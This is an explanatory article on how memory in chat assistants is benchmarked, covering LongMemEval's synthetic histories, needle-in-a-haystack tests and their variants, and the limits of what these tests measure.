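# Benchmarks for memory in conversational AI: synthetic long histories, needle-in-a-haystack tests and their limits

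## What is a memory test for a chat assistant?

A memory test for a chat assistant measures whether the assistant can use, in a new conversation, what a user told it in earlier ones. The tester supplies a record of past chats, asks a question that depends on them, and compares the reply with a reference answer. Researchers have built such tests since about 2021. Interest has grown as people have begun to use assistants for months at a time, for example as companions or secretaries, and to expect them to remember what they were told.

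A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. In ordinary use, conversations don't change the model, so it retains nothing from a chat after the chat ends. An assistant can use last month's chat only if the software around the model gives the model some of that chat's text, or notes about it. This text has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can read at once. Engineers measure windows in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a window of 100,000 tokens holds roughly 75,000 words.

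A session is one continuous chat between a user and an assistant, usually with a date and time attached. A history is the dated sequence of sessions that a system receives before anyone asks it a question.

### Two ways to bring the past back

The simplest memory method puts the whole history into the context window for every question. This leaves nothing out but uses many tokens. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark with histories of about 115,000 tokens, and each question used about 113,700 input tokens.

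The other method uses a memory system, which is software that stores past sessions, or notes drawn from them, and fetches some of them to answer a question. The language model that writes the answer from the text it is given is called the reader. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into indexing (turning each session into stored items), retrieval (picking the few items most relevant to the question) and reading.

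*MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an early memory system for chat assistants, stored every turn of conversation with its date, added a summary of each day's events, and kept a running description of the user's personality. It turned each stored piece into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and fetched the pieces closest to the current conversation. It could also forget memories. The chance of keeping one fell with time according to $R = e^{-t/S}$, where $t$ is the time since the memory was stored or last recalled and $S$ is its strength. Strength starts at 1, and each recall adds 1 to it and resets $t$ to zero. When $t$ is 2, the chance is about 0.14 for a memory that has never been recalled and about 0.37 for one that has been recalled once.

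A memory system saves tokens only if the user asks enough questions about the same history. Lin and colleagues had a model condense each history into notes of at most 4,096 bytes, then gave the answering model those notes plus a few retrieved passages. On LongMemEval-S, answering a question this way took about 2,000 tokens, but writing the notes took about 113,700 because the model had to read the entire history once. Each history in that benchmark has only one question, so the method saved nothing overall. On LoCoMo, which has ten very long conversations with about 200 questions each, the method averaged 2,326 tokens per question, including note-writing, compared with 32,040 for reading the full history.

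### What one test item contains

Wu and colleagues write a test item as $(\mathbf{S}, q, t_q, a)$. $\mathbf{S}$ is the history, a list of sessions from oldest to newest, each with its date. $q$ is the user's question and $t_q$ the question's date, which falls after the last session. $a$ is either a short phrase or, for open-ended questions, a rubric that describes a good reply. Take an invented user with three sessions:

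| Date | What the user writes | Kind of session |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Asks for a packing list, and mentions that she is visiting her sister Ana in Porto, where Ana lives | Evidence session |
| 19 March | Asks for help shortening a cover letter | Filler session |
| 2 April | Asks how to post a lamp abroad, and mentions that Ana has just moved to Valencia | Evidence session |

On 20 April she asks which city her sister lives in. Answering "Valencia" requires information from two sessions, because the April session doesn't mention that Ana is her sister. The cover-letter session is irrelevant and only makes the history longer. If she had asked for ideas for a free weekend in May, no single phrase would be right, so the item would instead have a rubric under which a good reply takes into account that her sister now lives in Valencia. The answer key consists of the reference answer and labels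 for the sessions that support it. Published items are much longer than this one. For example, histories in LongMemEval-S have 38 to 62 sessions.

The system receives the sessions one by one and the question only at the end, which makes the task harder. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a history of eight coin tosses and a question about the result of one of them. A system that writes its notes before it receives the question must keep all eight results to guarantee a correct answer, whereas it would need only one if the question came first. Similarly, a memory system writing notes on 4 March has no information about whether the packing list, the trip or the sister's name will matter in April.

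### Three comparison runs

If a memory system answers "Porto", it gets the question wrong, but the score doesn't show why. The system may never have stored the April session, it may have stored the session but failed to retrieve it, or the reader may have received text naming both cities and chosen the old one. Researchers separate these causes by asking the same questions again and changing the text they give the reader.

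In the full-context baseline, the reader gets the entire history without a memory system. Nothing can be lost in storage or search, so the score depends on how well the reader finds and combines the relevant sentences in a long text. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) reports 89.20% correct for this baseline on LongMemEval, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a window of one million tokens, and treats the figure as an upper bound. A full-context score is an upper bound only if the reader can handle the length. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the full LongMemEval-S histories, and it answered 51.60% of the questions correctly. Their own memory system reached 73.20% by passing on about 1,200 tokens per question. Some researchers therefore report the baseline without ranking it, as *ContextFact* (2026) does in its LoCoMo results.

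An evidence-only run, often called the "oracle" setting, gives the reader just the evidence sessions. For the invented user, those are the sessions of 4 March and 2 April, without the cover letter. A perfect memory system would deliver this text, so any remaining errors come from the reader or the question itself. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly from the evidence sessions and 60.6% from the full history of about 115,000 tokens. Because the model and questions were the same, the 26-point loss comes from the filler. The evidence-only score rose to 92.4% when the researchers told GPT-4o to write notes on each session before answering.

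Benchmark builders also use this run to discard bad questions. In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) kept a generated question only if several models could answer it reliably when given the evidence. Fewer than 5% of the generated examples passed all the checks.

The question-only run gives the reader the question without any history, so it measures how well the reader can guess. Chen and Paracha report a score of 6.40% on LongMemEval-S, or 32 of 500 questions. This overstates how well the reader guesses, because 30 of the 500 questions ask about something the history never mentions, and the right response is to admit not knowing. The reader got all 30 of these right, but only two of the other 470.

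Guessing works much better on other tests. On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test about user preferences, Lin and colleagues' two readers scored 0.457 and 0.365 with no history, against 0.626 and 0.593 with all of it. On PERMA, a benchmark of personalised tasks, Chen and Paracha's agent completed 74.23% of the single-domain tasks with no memory and 81.56% with the full history. Someone who saw only the 81.56% could easily credit memory for a result that comes mostly from common sense. One remedy is to remove guessable questions beforehand. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with images and voice messages, does this with a question-only prompt that forbids the model to claim access to past material.

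Chen and Paracha turn the comparison into a definition. Let $y(x,M)$ be 1 if the agent succeeds at request $x$ with memory $M$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\varnothing$ stand for no memory. The utility of the memory is then

$$U(x,M) = y(x,M) - y(x,\varnothing).$$

Memory's effect on each request is scored 1 if it corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. On PERMA's single-domain multiple-choice questions, a memory system called Letta corrected 13.48% of the answers and spoiled 10.64%, a net gain of under three points.

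### The first tests

The Multi-Session Chat dataset dates from 2021, when chatbots read at most 128 tokens of conversation. To build it, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021), in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, paid online workers to chat in pairs over as many as five sessions. Each worker played a character described in a few sentences. Between sessions, the workers pretended that hours or days had passed. Sometimes a new worker took over a character and read summaries of the earlier sessions to stay consistent with them.

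The resulting conversations averaged 1,614 tokens. The test measured perplexity instead of having the model answer questions. Perplexity is lower when a model better predicts the words a person actually wrote next. Access to the earlier sessions lowered perplexity in the fifth session only slightly, from 9.30 to 9.08. The drop was larger on that session's opening message, from 10.46 to 7.94, since people who resume a chat often begin with something they already know about each other.

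Two years later MemoryBank came much closer to the present form. Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT play 15 virtual users over ten days of conversation, then wrote 194 questions by hand, half in English and half in Chinese. One user, Gary, asks on 3 May for ways to relieve stress, and on 10 May asks which ways the assistant recommended. Human annotators scored separately whether the system retrieved the right memory and whether its reply was correct. In English, the version built on ChatGPT had the lowest retrieval score of the three tested (0.763) but the highest score for correct replies (0.716). The version built on ChatGLM, a smaller model, scored higher on retrieval (0.809) but much lower on correct replies (0.438).

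These histories soon became too short. Pakhomov and colleagues put Multi-Session Chat at 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and MemoryBank at about 5,000, which a model with a 100,000-token window handles easily. When the whole history fits in the window, a system with no memory can pass. Wu and colleagues responded by making the length of the histories adjustable, an idea they took from the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short fact in a long document. Their two standard lengths are about 115,000 and about 1.5 million tokens. Only the shorter fits in Gemini 2.5 Pro's window.

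### Why the histories are artificial

Researchers invent conversations for these tests mainly because messaging platforms own the real logs and privacy rules out publishing them, as Xu and colleagues explained in 2021. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) did release real chats in *RealCompanion*, which contains 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion over as many as 120 days. The participants consented, but the researchers still had to rewrite every message to replace names and other identifying details.

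With real logs, someone also has to work out afterwards which messages depend on the past, and on which part of it. In a random sample of 1,169 test items from these chats, only about 40 needed anything from outside the current thread. The labelling is error-prone. Behnam and colleagues used models to propose links between a message and the stored facts about the person, and checked each link against the conversation. The final pass reduced 1,544 proposed links to 752.

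Real conversations also take a long time to collect. The ten participants in *REALTALK* (2025) wrote to each other for 21 days, and most of the chats came to between 16,000 and 18,000 words. That is perhaps 23,000 tokens, a fifth of one standard LongMemEval-S history. Paying strangers to chat for longer is hardly practical, because online piecework usually comes in jobs of a few minutes.

An invented history avoids these problems. The builder first decides that Ana has moved to Valencia, then has a language model write a chat in which the fact comes up, so the answer key exists before the conversation does. This exposes no real person's secrets, and the builder can produce a history of any length in hours. The drawback is that the test measures performance on conversations that never took place.

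### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Memory in a chat assistant is a construct, which the 2026 paper describes as something that can't be measured directly, unlike a person's height.

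*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that takes its questions from an exam students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the sums easy, so a model may do very well and still fail on larger numbers. Its score is accurate for that exam, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of mathematical ability in general. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for the validity of their test.

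Agreement between tests is one such piece of evidence. If two benchmarks both measure memory, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. In Chen and Paracha's results, plain search over the raw chat text scored 74.61% on LoCoMo, while a memory system called LangMem scored 32.08%. On PrefEval, which checks whether an assistant follows a preference the user stated earlier, LangMem scored 40.70% and plain search 13.10%. One reversal doesn't settle much, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that both tests measure a single ability.

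## What does the needle-in-a-haystack test measure, and what does it miss?

The needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a language model can find one sentence (the needle) planted in a long text (the haystack) and use it to answer a question. LongMemEval has a similar structure, with evidence sessions as the needles and filler sessions as the haystack, so research on needle tests is directly relevant to memory scores. A needle test is in effect a full-context baseline, since the model is given the whole text and has no memory system.

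### Kamradt's procedure

The passkey test is an early form of the needle-in-a-haystack test. *Landmark Attention* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) applied it to a model design that retrieves selected blocks of earlier text. The tester hides a number in filler that repeats a few sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow.") and asks the model for the number.

Six months later Greg Kamradt did the same with real prose as the filler. The code that Kamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, released works like this:

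1. Join essays by the investor Paul Graham and cut the result to a chosen length, say 64,000 tokens.
2. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, say a quarter of the way down. Kamradt's needle claimed that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.
3. Give the model the text and ask, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"
4. Have a second language model, an LLM judge, compare the reply with the needle and grade it.
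5. Repeat for every combination of length and depth, and colour a grid by the scores.

Kamradt tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 8 November 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 21 November. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show GPT-4 Turbo's results for 15 text lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the needle placed at 15 depths in each. In the longer texts, the model began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% of the way down. He tested Claude 2.1 at 35 lengths up to 200,000 tokens and 35 depths, and its accuracy fell progressively as the text grew.

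In the Claude 2.1 grid, 20 of the 35 depths lie in the first or last tenth of the text. This shows performance near the edges in detail, but a plain average over the grid weights the edges far more heavily than the middle, where GPT-4 Turbo had trouble.

### How much depends on the prompt

About two weeks later, Anthropic replied in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. The model had scored 27% on the test, and many of its wrong replies stated that the essays gave no definite answer. Anthropic attributed this to training the model not to make claims a document doesn't support, which also made it less likely to answer from a single out-of-place sentence. When Anthropic began the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose to 98%.

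As a control, Anthropic asked about a line already in the essays, where Graham recalls photographing his company's website just before news broke of its sale to Yahoo. With the original prompt, Claude 2.1 answered correctly wherever the line stood. The post also reports 90% to 95% on this question with the added words and calls that an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the original prompt working at every position. Still, the jump from 27% to 98% makes it very unlikely that the model couldn't find the sandwich sentence.

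The remedy could cause errors that a needle test can't detect. The added words imply that a relevant sentence exists. In a memory test it sometimes doesn't, as with LongMemEval's unanswerable questions, and the prompt could lead a model to answer anyway.

GPT-4 Turbo's weak region also failed to reappear in a re-run. A developer who posted *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K* on OpenAI's forum repeated the test with the same needle and question, at seven lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens and seven depths from 20% to 80%. The model answered correctly in all 49 cases. The developer had called OpenAI's interface directly and suspected the software library that earlier testers had used, but nobody in the thread confirmed this. With one trial per combination of length and depth, the result mainly shows that the 2023 grids depended on details of the set-up unrelated to the model's context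 window.

The needle matters too. Machlab (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, kept the Graham essays and swapped the needle and its question. GPT-4 Turbo's results, over 25 lengths and 25 depths, were:

| Needle | Score |
|---|---|
| A startup called PistachioAI received a patent before its first large funding round | 100% |
| The sandwich sentence, moved to the invented town of Thornfield Hollow | 93.7% |
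| The sandwich sentence, set in San Francisco | 68.2% |

When GPT-4 Turbo failed on San Francisco, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge and Fisherman's Wharf, drawing on its training although the prompt told it to use only the text provided. It did much better on Thornfield Hollow, an invented town that is just as out of place among essays on startups, so an out-of-place needle can't be the whole explanation. Knowledge that competes with the needle explains more. The pattern isn't universal, since Llama 2 13B, a small open model, did slightly better on San Francisco than on Thornfield Hollow.

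The scoring method also inflates these percentages. The judge in this experiment graded each reply from 1 to 5, and Machlab divided the total by the maximum possible, so a model that got everything wrong would still score 20%. If every San Francisco reply earned either a 1 or a 5, a score of 68.2% means that the model was right about 60% of the time.

### Why later models score close to 100%

By 2025 the standard test no longer distinguished between strong models. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber) and *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) both start from the fact that current models score almost perfectly on it.

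Part of the reason is real improvement. Machlab compared two versions of Mistral 7B, an open model, that were the same size. The makers had trained the second version's base model on windows of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000 and changed how it processes position and distant text. The score on the Thornfield Hollow needle rose from 40.9% for the first version to 94.8% for the second.

The test is also easy because a model can find the needle by matching words, without working out what the sentence means. Eight of the eleven words in the question about San Francisco also occur in the needle. Machlab's version asks for the "best" thing to do instead of the "most fun", and nine of its ten words occur in the needle.

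The needle also differs from the text around it. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) argue that an unrelated needle is easier to retrieve. An out-of-place sentence made Claude 2.1 do worse, but it may help a model that doesn't hesitate. Hong and colleagues tested this by putting needles about writing advice and needles about search software into two haystacks, one made of Graham's essays and the other of research papers. In the essays, models did significantly better on the software needles, which stood out from the text. In the research papers, the choice of needle made almost no difference. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that two topics are too few to settle the question.

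### More needles and other work

One way to make the test harder is to plant more than one needle. Kamradt's software later gained this option. The first needle goes in at a chosen depth $d$ (in per cent), and the others follow at equal intervals of

$$\frac{100-d}{n}$$

for $n$ needles, so ten needles starting at 40% sit at 40%, 46%, 52% and so on to 94%. One set of needles names three pizza toppings, figs, prosciutto and goat cheese, and a full answer requires all three.

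*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) varies the needle test systematically. Each needle gives a number for a label, as in "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", which makes variants easy to generate. In one variant, other needles give numbers for other labels, and the model must ignore them. In another, several needles give different numbers for the same label, and the model must return all of them.

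RULER also has tasks that require more than retrieval. In variable tracking, the text contains scattered lines such as "VAR X2 = X1", and the model must list every variable that ends up with a given value. In the word-counting tasks, the model must name the most frequent words in a long list, so nearly all of the text matters. A fourth group hides the passage that answers a question among unrelated passages. RULER has 13 tasks in total, with 500 examples of each at every context length.

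Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models could do at 4,000 tokens, so that a lower score at greater length would reflect the length. As a pass mark they took 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. These are five of the 17 models, with average scores in per cent:

| Model | Advertised window | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Longest length passed |
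|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128,000 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 64,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 | 64,000 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 | 32,000 |
| Yi 34B | 200,000 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 | 32,000 |

Nearly all of these models were close to perfect on the passkey test and on a single needle. The pass mark is a convention, and a slightly different one would move some models up or down a step, but it wouldn't change Qwen2's fall from 96.9% to 53.7%.

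Hsieh and colleagues studied Yi 34B's errors most closely. When they filled the entire haystack with competing needles, the model's score at 256,000 tokens dropped by about 40 points. It often returned a number located near the correct one, which suggests that it had found the right region but not the exact line. On one word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its output was copied from the worked example in the prompt.

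The same team warns against overinterpreting the scores. They could not check whether variable tracking or word counting predicts anything about ordinary use, because they had no realistic task that was easy enough to score. They also report one figure per context length, without breaking results down by needle depth as Kamradt's grid did.

Needles can also go inside a conversation. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long chat in which the user makes many similar requests, and it has to retrieve the response to one of them, identified by its order. For example, the user might ask for a poem about the sea three times, among requests for other poems and other texts about the sea, and the model then has to retrieve the second sea poem. Matching words would find all three, so the model also has to track their order. OpenAI published a dataset of this kind in 2025.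 A long chat is closer than a set of essays to what a chat assistant has to remember, but people seldom refer to old chats by their place in a sequence.

### Needles that don't share words with the question

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes nearly all the words that the question and the needle share. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" They have only the word "to" in common. To find the needle, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and make that connection as it reads, because the wording doesn't point to it.

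Small open models do badly on this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%.

Hong and colleagues object that NoLiMa mixes two abilities, because 72.4% of its pairs need outside knowledge. A model that has never learned where the Kiasma museum is will fail at any length. The objection partly applies to Qwen2.5-7B, which was already wrong more often than right at 4,000 tokens. It can't explain the further loss at 32,000, since the filler grew while the facts the model had learned stayed the same. The 2026 paper gives another reason to think that much of the difficulty is in finding the needle. Its method uses the question to guide how the model handles the position of words, and with it Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.5% at 4,000 tokens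 and 29.1% at 32,000.

To separate wording from knowledge, Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles for each of two questions, all of which answer the question but in wording more or less close to it. They measured closeness with embedding models, programs that turn a sentence into a vector. For a question vector $a$ and a needle vector $b$, the similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

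which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. Averaged over five embedding models, the needles for the Graham essays ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. The researchers then ran 18 models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight lengths and eleven needle positions. In short texts the models did well even on the needles least like the question. As the text grew, scores on those needles fell faster than scores on the close matches. Depth made no notable difference, unlike in Kamradt's GPT-4 Turbo grid.

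### The filler matters

Kamradt's test treats the haystack as padding. Hong and colleagues changed it in two ways and found that both affect the score.

They first added distractors, sentences on the needle's topic that don't quite answer the question. The question was what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice, one gave the classmate's worst advice, one gave advice from a high school classmate, and one gave advice that the writer had once thought the best "but not anymore". A single distractor lowered scores, and all four lowered them further, with a larger effect in longer texts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

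The "not anymore" sentence is the closest these experiments come to including a changed fact. It corresponds to the invented user's outdated message about Porto.

The other change was to shuffle the haystack's sentences into random order. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text, though one would expect a planted sentence to be easier to spot in coherent prose, where it interrupts an argument. Hong and colleagues offer no firm explanation. The result matters for anyone building a chat history out of separate sessions, because it shows that the arrangement of the filler can change a score even when the evidence and the question stay the same.

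Hong and colleagues work for Chroma, a company that provides retrieval for AI applications and gains if customers believe long inputs are unreliable. They released their code and needles, so others can check the findings.

HaystackCraft, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses search results as filler. It draws on all of English Wikipedia, nearly seven million articles, and has 500 questions, some of which require up to four articles. For each question, the text includes the articles that hold the answer, plus the other articles that a search program ranks highest, added until the text reaches the target length. The filler therefore consists of articles that seem relevant but don't hold the answer. A memory system produces similar text when it fetches the ten items that look most relevant and only one of them is. In that respect, HaystackCraft models what the reader receives better than a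 test that uses essays as filler.

The researchers chose filler text with two search programs, one that matches words and one that matches meaning by comparing vectors. All twelve models tested lost accuracy as the text grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the longer lengths, filler chosen by the vector search was harder for eleven of them. Re-ranking the search results by the links between Wikipedia articles helped almost every model, by as much as 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. The needle articles were always present, so these differences come from the choice and order of the surrounding text.

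In a further test, eight models searched in several rounds, rewriting the query after each. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when forced to take two or three rounds, because a mistake in one round affected the next search. GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5 in a single round, but its performance fell sharply over several.

### Where models stood in 2026

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, built an easy test and a hard one, at lengths from 10,000 to a million characters (somewhat over 200,000 tokens).

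In the easy test, the researchers planted two facts at random places among unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that required both. They drew the filler from a pool of 66,834 facts and built a new haystack for each of the 100 trials at each length. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters. Good models no longer have serious trouble combining two planted facts in a long text, provided the filler looks nothing like those facts.

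The hard test uses needles from NoLiMa. One states that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. In one version, a second needle states the piece of general knowledge that links the first to the question. The model has to answer and also cite the lines it relied on. The models cited the two needles at these rates, in per cent:

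| Model | Needle about the character | Needle with the linking fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 26.1 | 29.4 |

Sonnet 4.5's 21.4% doesn't necessarily mean that it overlooked the linking fact, since a model that already knows what brandade contains doesn't need to look it up. Its 64.6% on the other needle is harder to explain this way, because it could learn about Stuart only from the text.

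The researchers then used a second needle that contradicts general knowledge, so that models could not rely on that knowledge to answer. GLM-5.2's share of correct answers fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered mostly correctly but cited the evidence less reliably. This matters for memory because what a user tells an assistant often differs from what is generally true, and the assistant should go by what the user said.

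Requiring citations also improved accuracy. At lengths from 300,000 to 900,000 characters, Sonnet and Gemini models scored 9 to 19 points higher when they had to cite the lines that supported their answers. As with the sentence Anthropic added in 2023, telling the models to look for evidence first helped them find answers they were already capable of finding.

The strongest models in these tests have mastered the original needle test and nearly mastered NoLiMa's version. Scores on realistic documents are lower. Banerjee and colleagues gave models eleven research papers at a time, with questions that identified the right paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. GPT-5 scored 0.605 out of 1, and two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.671 and 0.697. The comparison with the needle tests is loose, because it rests on 38 questions that are also harder in themselves.

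### What the design gives a benchmark builder

The method's great advantage is control. The builder decides how long the text is and where the evidence sits, and knows the right answer without paying anyone to find it. If the needle and question stay fixed while the filler grows, any drop in score comes from the added filler. A short run checks that models can answer the question. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that every frontier model answered and cited correctly at least 98% of the time at 10,000 characters before they drew conclusions from longer texts. The builder can also easily use new filler for every trial, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by having seen the test in training.

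An assistant's memory also has to handle things that a haystack of essays doesn't contain, such as facts about a person that change. RULER's variant with several numbers for one label rewards a model for returning all of them, but a user who asks where her sister lives wants only the current city. Dates are missing too. MRCR comes closest, with its numbered requests, but its answers don't depend on whether two events are a day or a year apart. Most needle tests also hide only one or two pieces of evidence, while a question such as how many books a user has finished since January may draw on a dozen chats, none of which mentions a total.

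The needle test's largest gap is that it doesn't measure how well a system chooses what to store. The model sees the question and the entire text at the same time, so it never has to decide what is worth keeping. If a memory system had to take notes on Graham's essays before seeing the question, sensible notes would cover startups and writing and leave out the sandwich in Dolores Park. The system would then fail Kamradt's test because of that omission.

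## How is a long chat history built around a question?

The builder of a test history starts with a question and its answer. Language models then write the few conversations that contain the answer, and the builder surrounds these with many that don't. LongMemEval is the clearest example because Wu and colleagues published their prompts, their proportions and the program that assembles the histories. The system being tested sees the question only after the history, so the design also tests what the system stores, which a needle test doesn't.

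### From a topic to a question

Wu and colleagues began with a list of 164 attributes, which are topics on which a user might tell an assistant something personal. They compiled it by hand to cover subjects that often come up in such chats. Its five categories differ greatly in size:

| Category | Number of attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 99 | Commuting, grocery shopping, aquarium keeping |
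| Belongings | 23 | Cars, jewellery, musical instruments |
| Life events | 20 | Job promotions, illness or surgeries, loss of loved ones |
| Situational context | 15 | Furniture, room lighting, time of day |
| Demographic information | 7 | Age, nationality, occupation |

For each attribute, Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote a background paragraph about an imaginary person. Its prompt was to imagine a user who wants to record recent personal facts on the topic, and to write a long text with several facts or events spread over days, weeks or months. The background for "occupation" describes a digital marketing specialist who works 40 hours a week on average, up to 50 in peak campaign seasons, and reports to a manager named Rachel.

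Llama then read a randomly chosen background and generated questions with answers for every question type, and GPT-4o generated more for three of the types. Most lacked depth and variety. Of the roughly 1,000 questions generated per type, Wu and colleagues kept about 5% after filtering and rewriting by hand.

Taken literally, these round figures give only 300 questions (5% of 1,000 for each of six types), but LongMemEval has 470 that the history can answer. (The other 30 are altered versions of ordinary questions.) The released files sort the questions into eight narrower tasks, which may explain the difference. If Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 questions for each task, keeping 470 would be a yield of just under 6%.

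The annotators then split each answer into evidence statements, the separate facts needed to work it out. For the marketing specialist, they chose a question about weekly working hours in peak season, with the answer 50. The background gives that number directly, but the annotators replaced it with two statements, that the user works 40 hours a week on average and that peak season adds 10. Neither statement is enough by itself, so answering the question requires information from two sessions. If a question or statement mentions time, the annotators also set its date at this stage.

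### Hiding the fact in a conversation

Wu and colleagues produced a separate session for each evidence statement by self-chat, in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. They used Llama 3 70B Instruct for this step too.

The model playing the user received the background, one evidence statement and the conversation so far. It was instructed to behave like an ordinary user who wants help or information, and to work the evidence statement into the conversation. Each message was limited to one or two simple sentences, on the grounds that real users seldom write more. The model was also told to keep a neutral tone and go straight to its next request, without thanking the assistant or reacting to its replies. If the question had other evidence statements, the model was to avoid mentioning them. The model playing the assistant had no instructions and simply replied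 to the messages. A chat ran for at most ten rounds, each with one user message and one reply, and ended sooner if either model returned an empty message.

Wu and colleagues wanted the user to reveal the fact indirectly. In their example, a user asks for help with car insurance and in doing so reveals having bought a car last month. The marketing specialist asks for help with a résumé and mentions the ten extra hours while listing things to emphasise. The prompt Wu and colleagues printed, for single-session questions, doesn't contain the word "indirectly", but the set-up requires the user to ask for something, and the user will usually mention the fact as a detail of that request.

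Indirect statements make the test harder for a system that takes notes. When human annotators typed some of these sessions into Coze, a commercial assistant with a memory feature, it often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned only in passing. A memory feature tuned to catch explicit statements ("I'm vegetarian") would do well on a test made of them but could still miss much of what people reveal in ordinary requests.

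After the self-chat, annotators read every session to check that the evidence was present, that no other evidence had leaked in and that the conversation ended naturally. They also rephrased stiff wording, especially dates and times, which models tend to express too formally. They edited about 70% of the sessions. In a few chats the model playing the user had slipped into the role of the assistant, and the annotators discarded those they couldn't repair.

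*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) gives an average of 1.9 evidence sessions per question, or about 950 sessions in total. The annotators must have edited about 650 of them.

The annotators also moved evidence statements to different places in the conversations and recorded where each one ended up. Most of the statements are still near the beginning of the chat.

Wu and colleagues report in their ethics statement that three researchers in language processing, each with more than three years' experience, did most of the manual work. Building and filtering the dataset took about 400 hours, or about 48 minutes for each of the 500 finished questions, including the time spent on rejected ones.

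### Filling in the rest of the history

The remaining sessions cost far less work, because a program selects them from existing material. For LongMemEval the filler always has the same composition:

| Share of filler | Source |
|---|---|
| 25% | ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT that users shared online |
| 25% | UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues written by models |
| 50% | Simulated sessions that Wu and colleagues made from other attributes |

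Only about a quarter of the filler therefore involves a real user. Wu and colleagues included the simulated half so that the filler would resemble the evidence sessions in topic and format. They drew it from attributes that shouldn't conflict with the question, since a filler session in which the user works 60 hours a week would spoil the marketing item. Some conflicts still got through, and in September 2025 they released a cleaned version of the histories.

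The program samples filler sessions at random and shuffles them together with the evidence sessions, which can put the evidence in the wrong order. In one item, a user mentions having attended three meetings of a bereavement support group and later mentions having attended five. If the later remark came first, the right answer would change. The program therefore swaps evidence sessions into the right order after the shuffle whenever their order matters.

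The program assigns dates last. If the annotators have set dates for the evidence, it keeps them and gives each filler session a random date that fits its place in the sequence. In the bereavement item, the two remarks are dated 11 May and 30 October 2023 and the question 7 November, according to Hindsight, a memory system whose makers publish its test results item by item. A filler session shuffled between the two remarks must therefore get a date between 11 May and 30 October. If the evidence has no preset dates, the program gives all the sessions random dates in May 2023.

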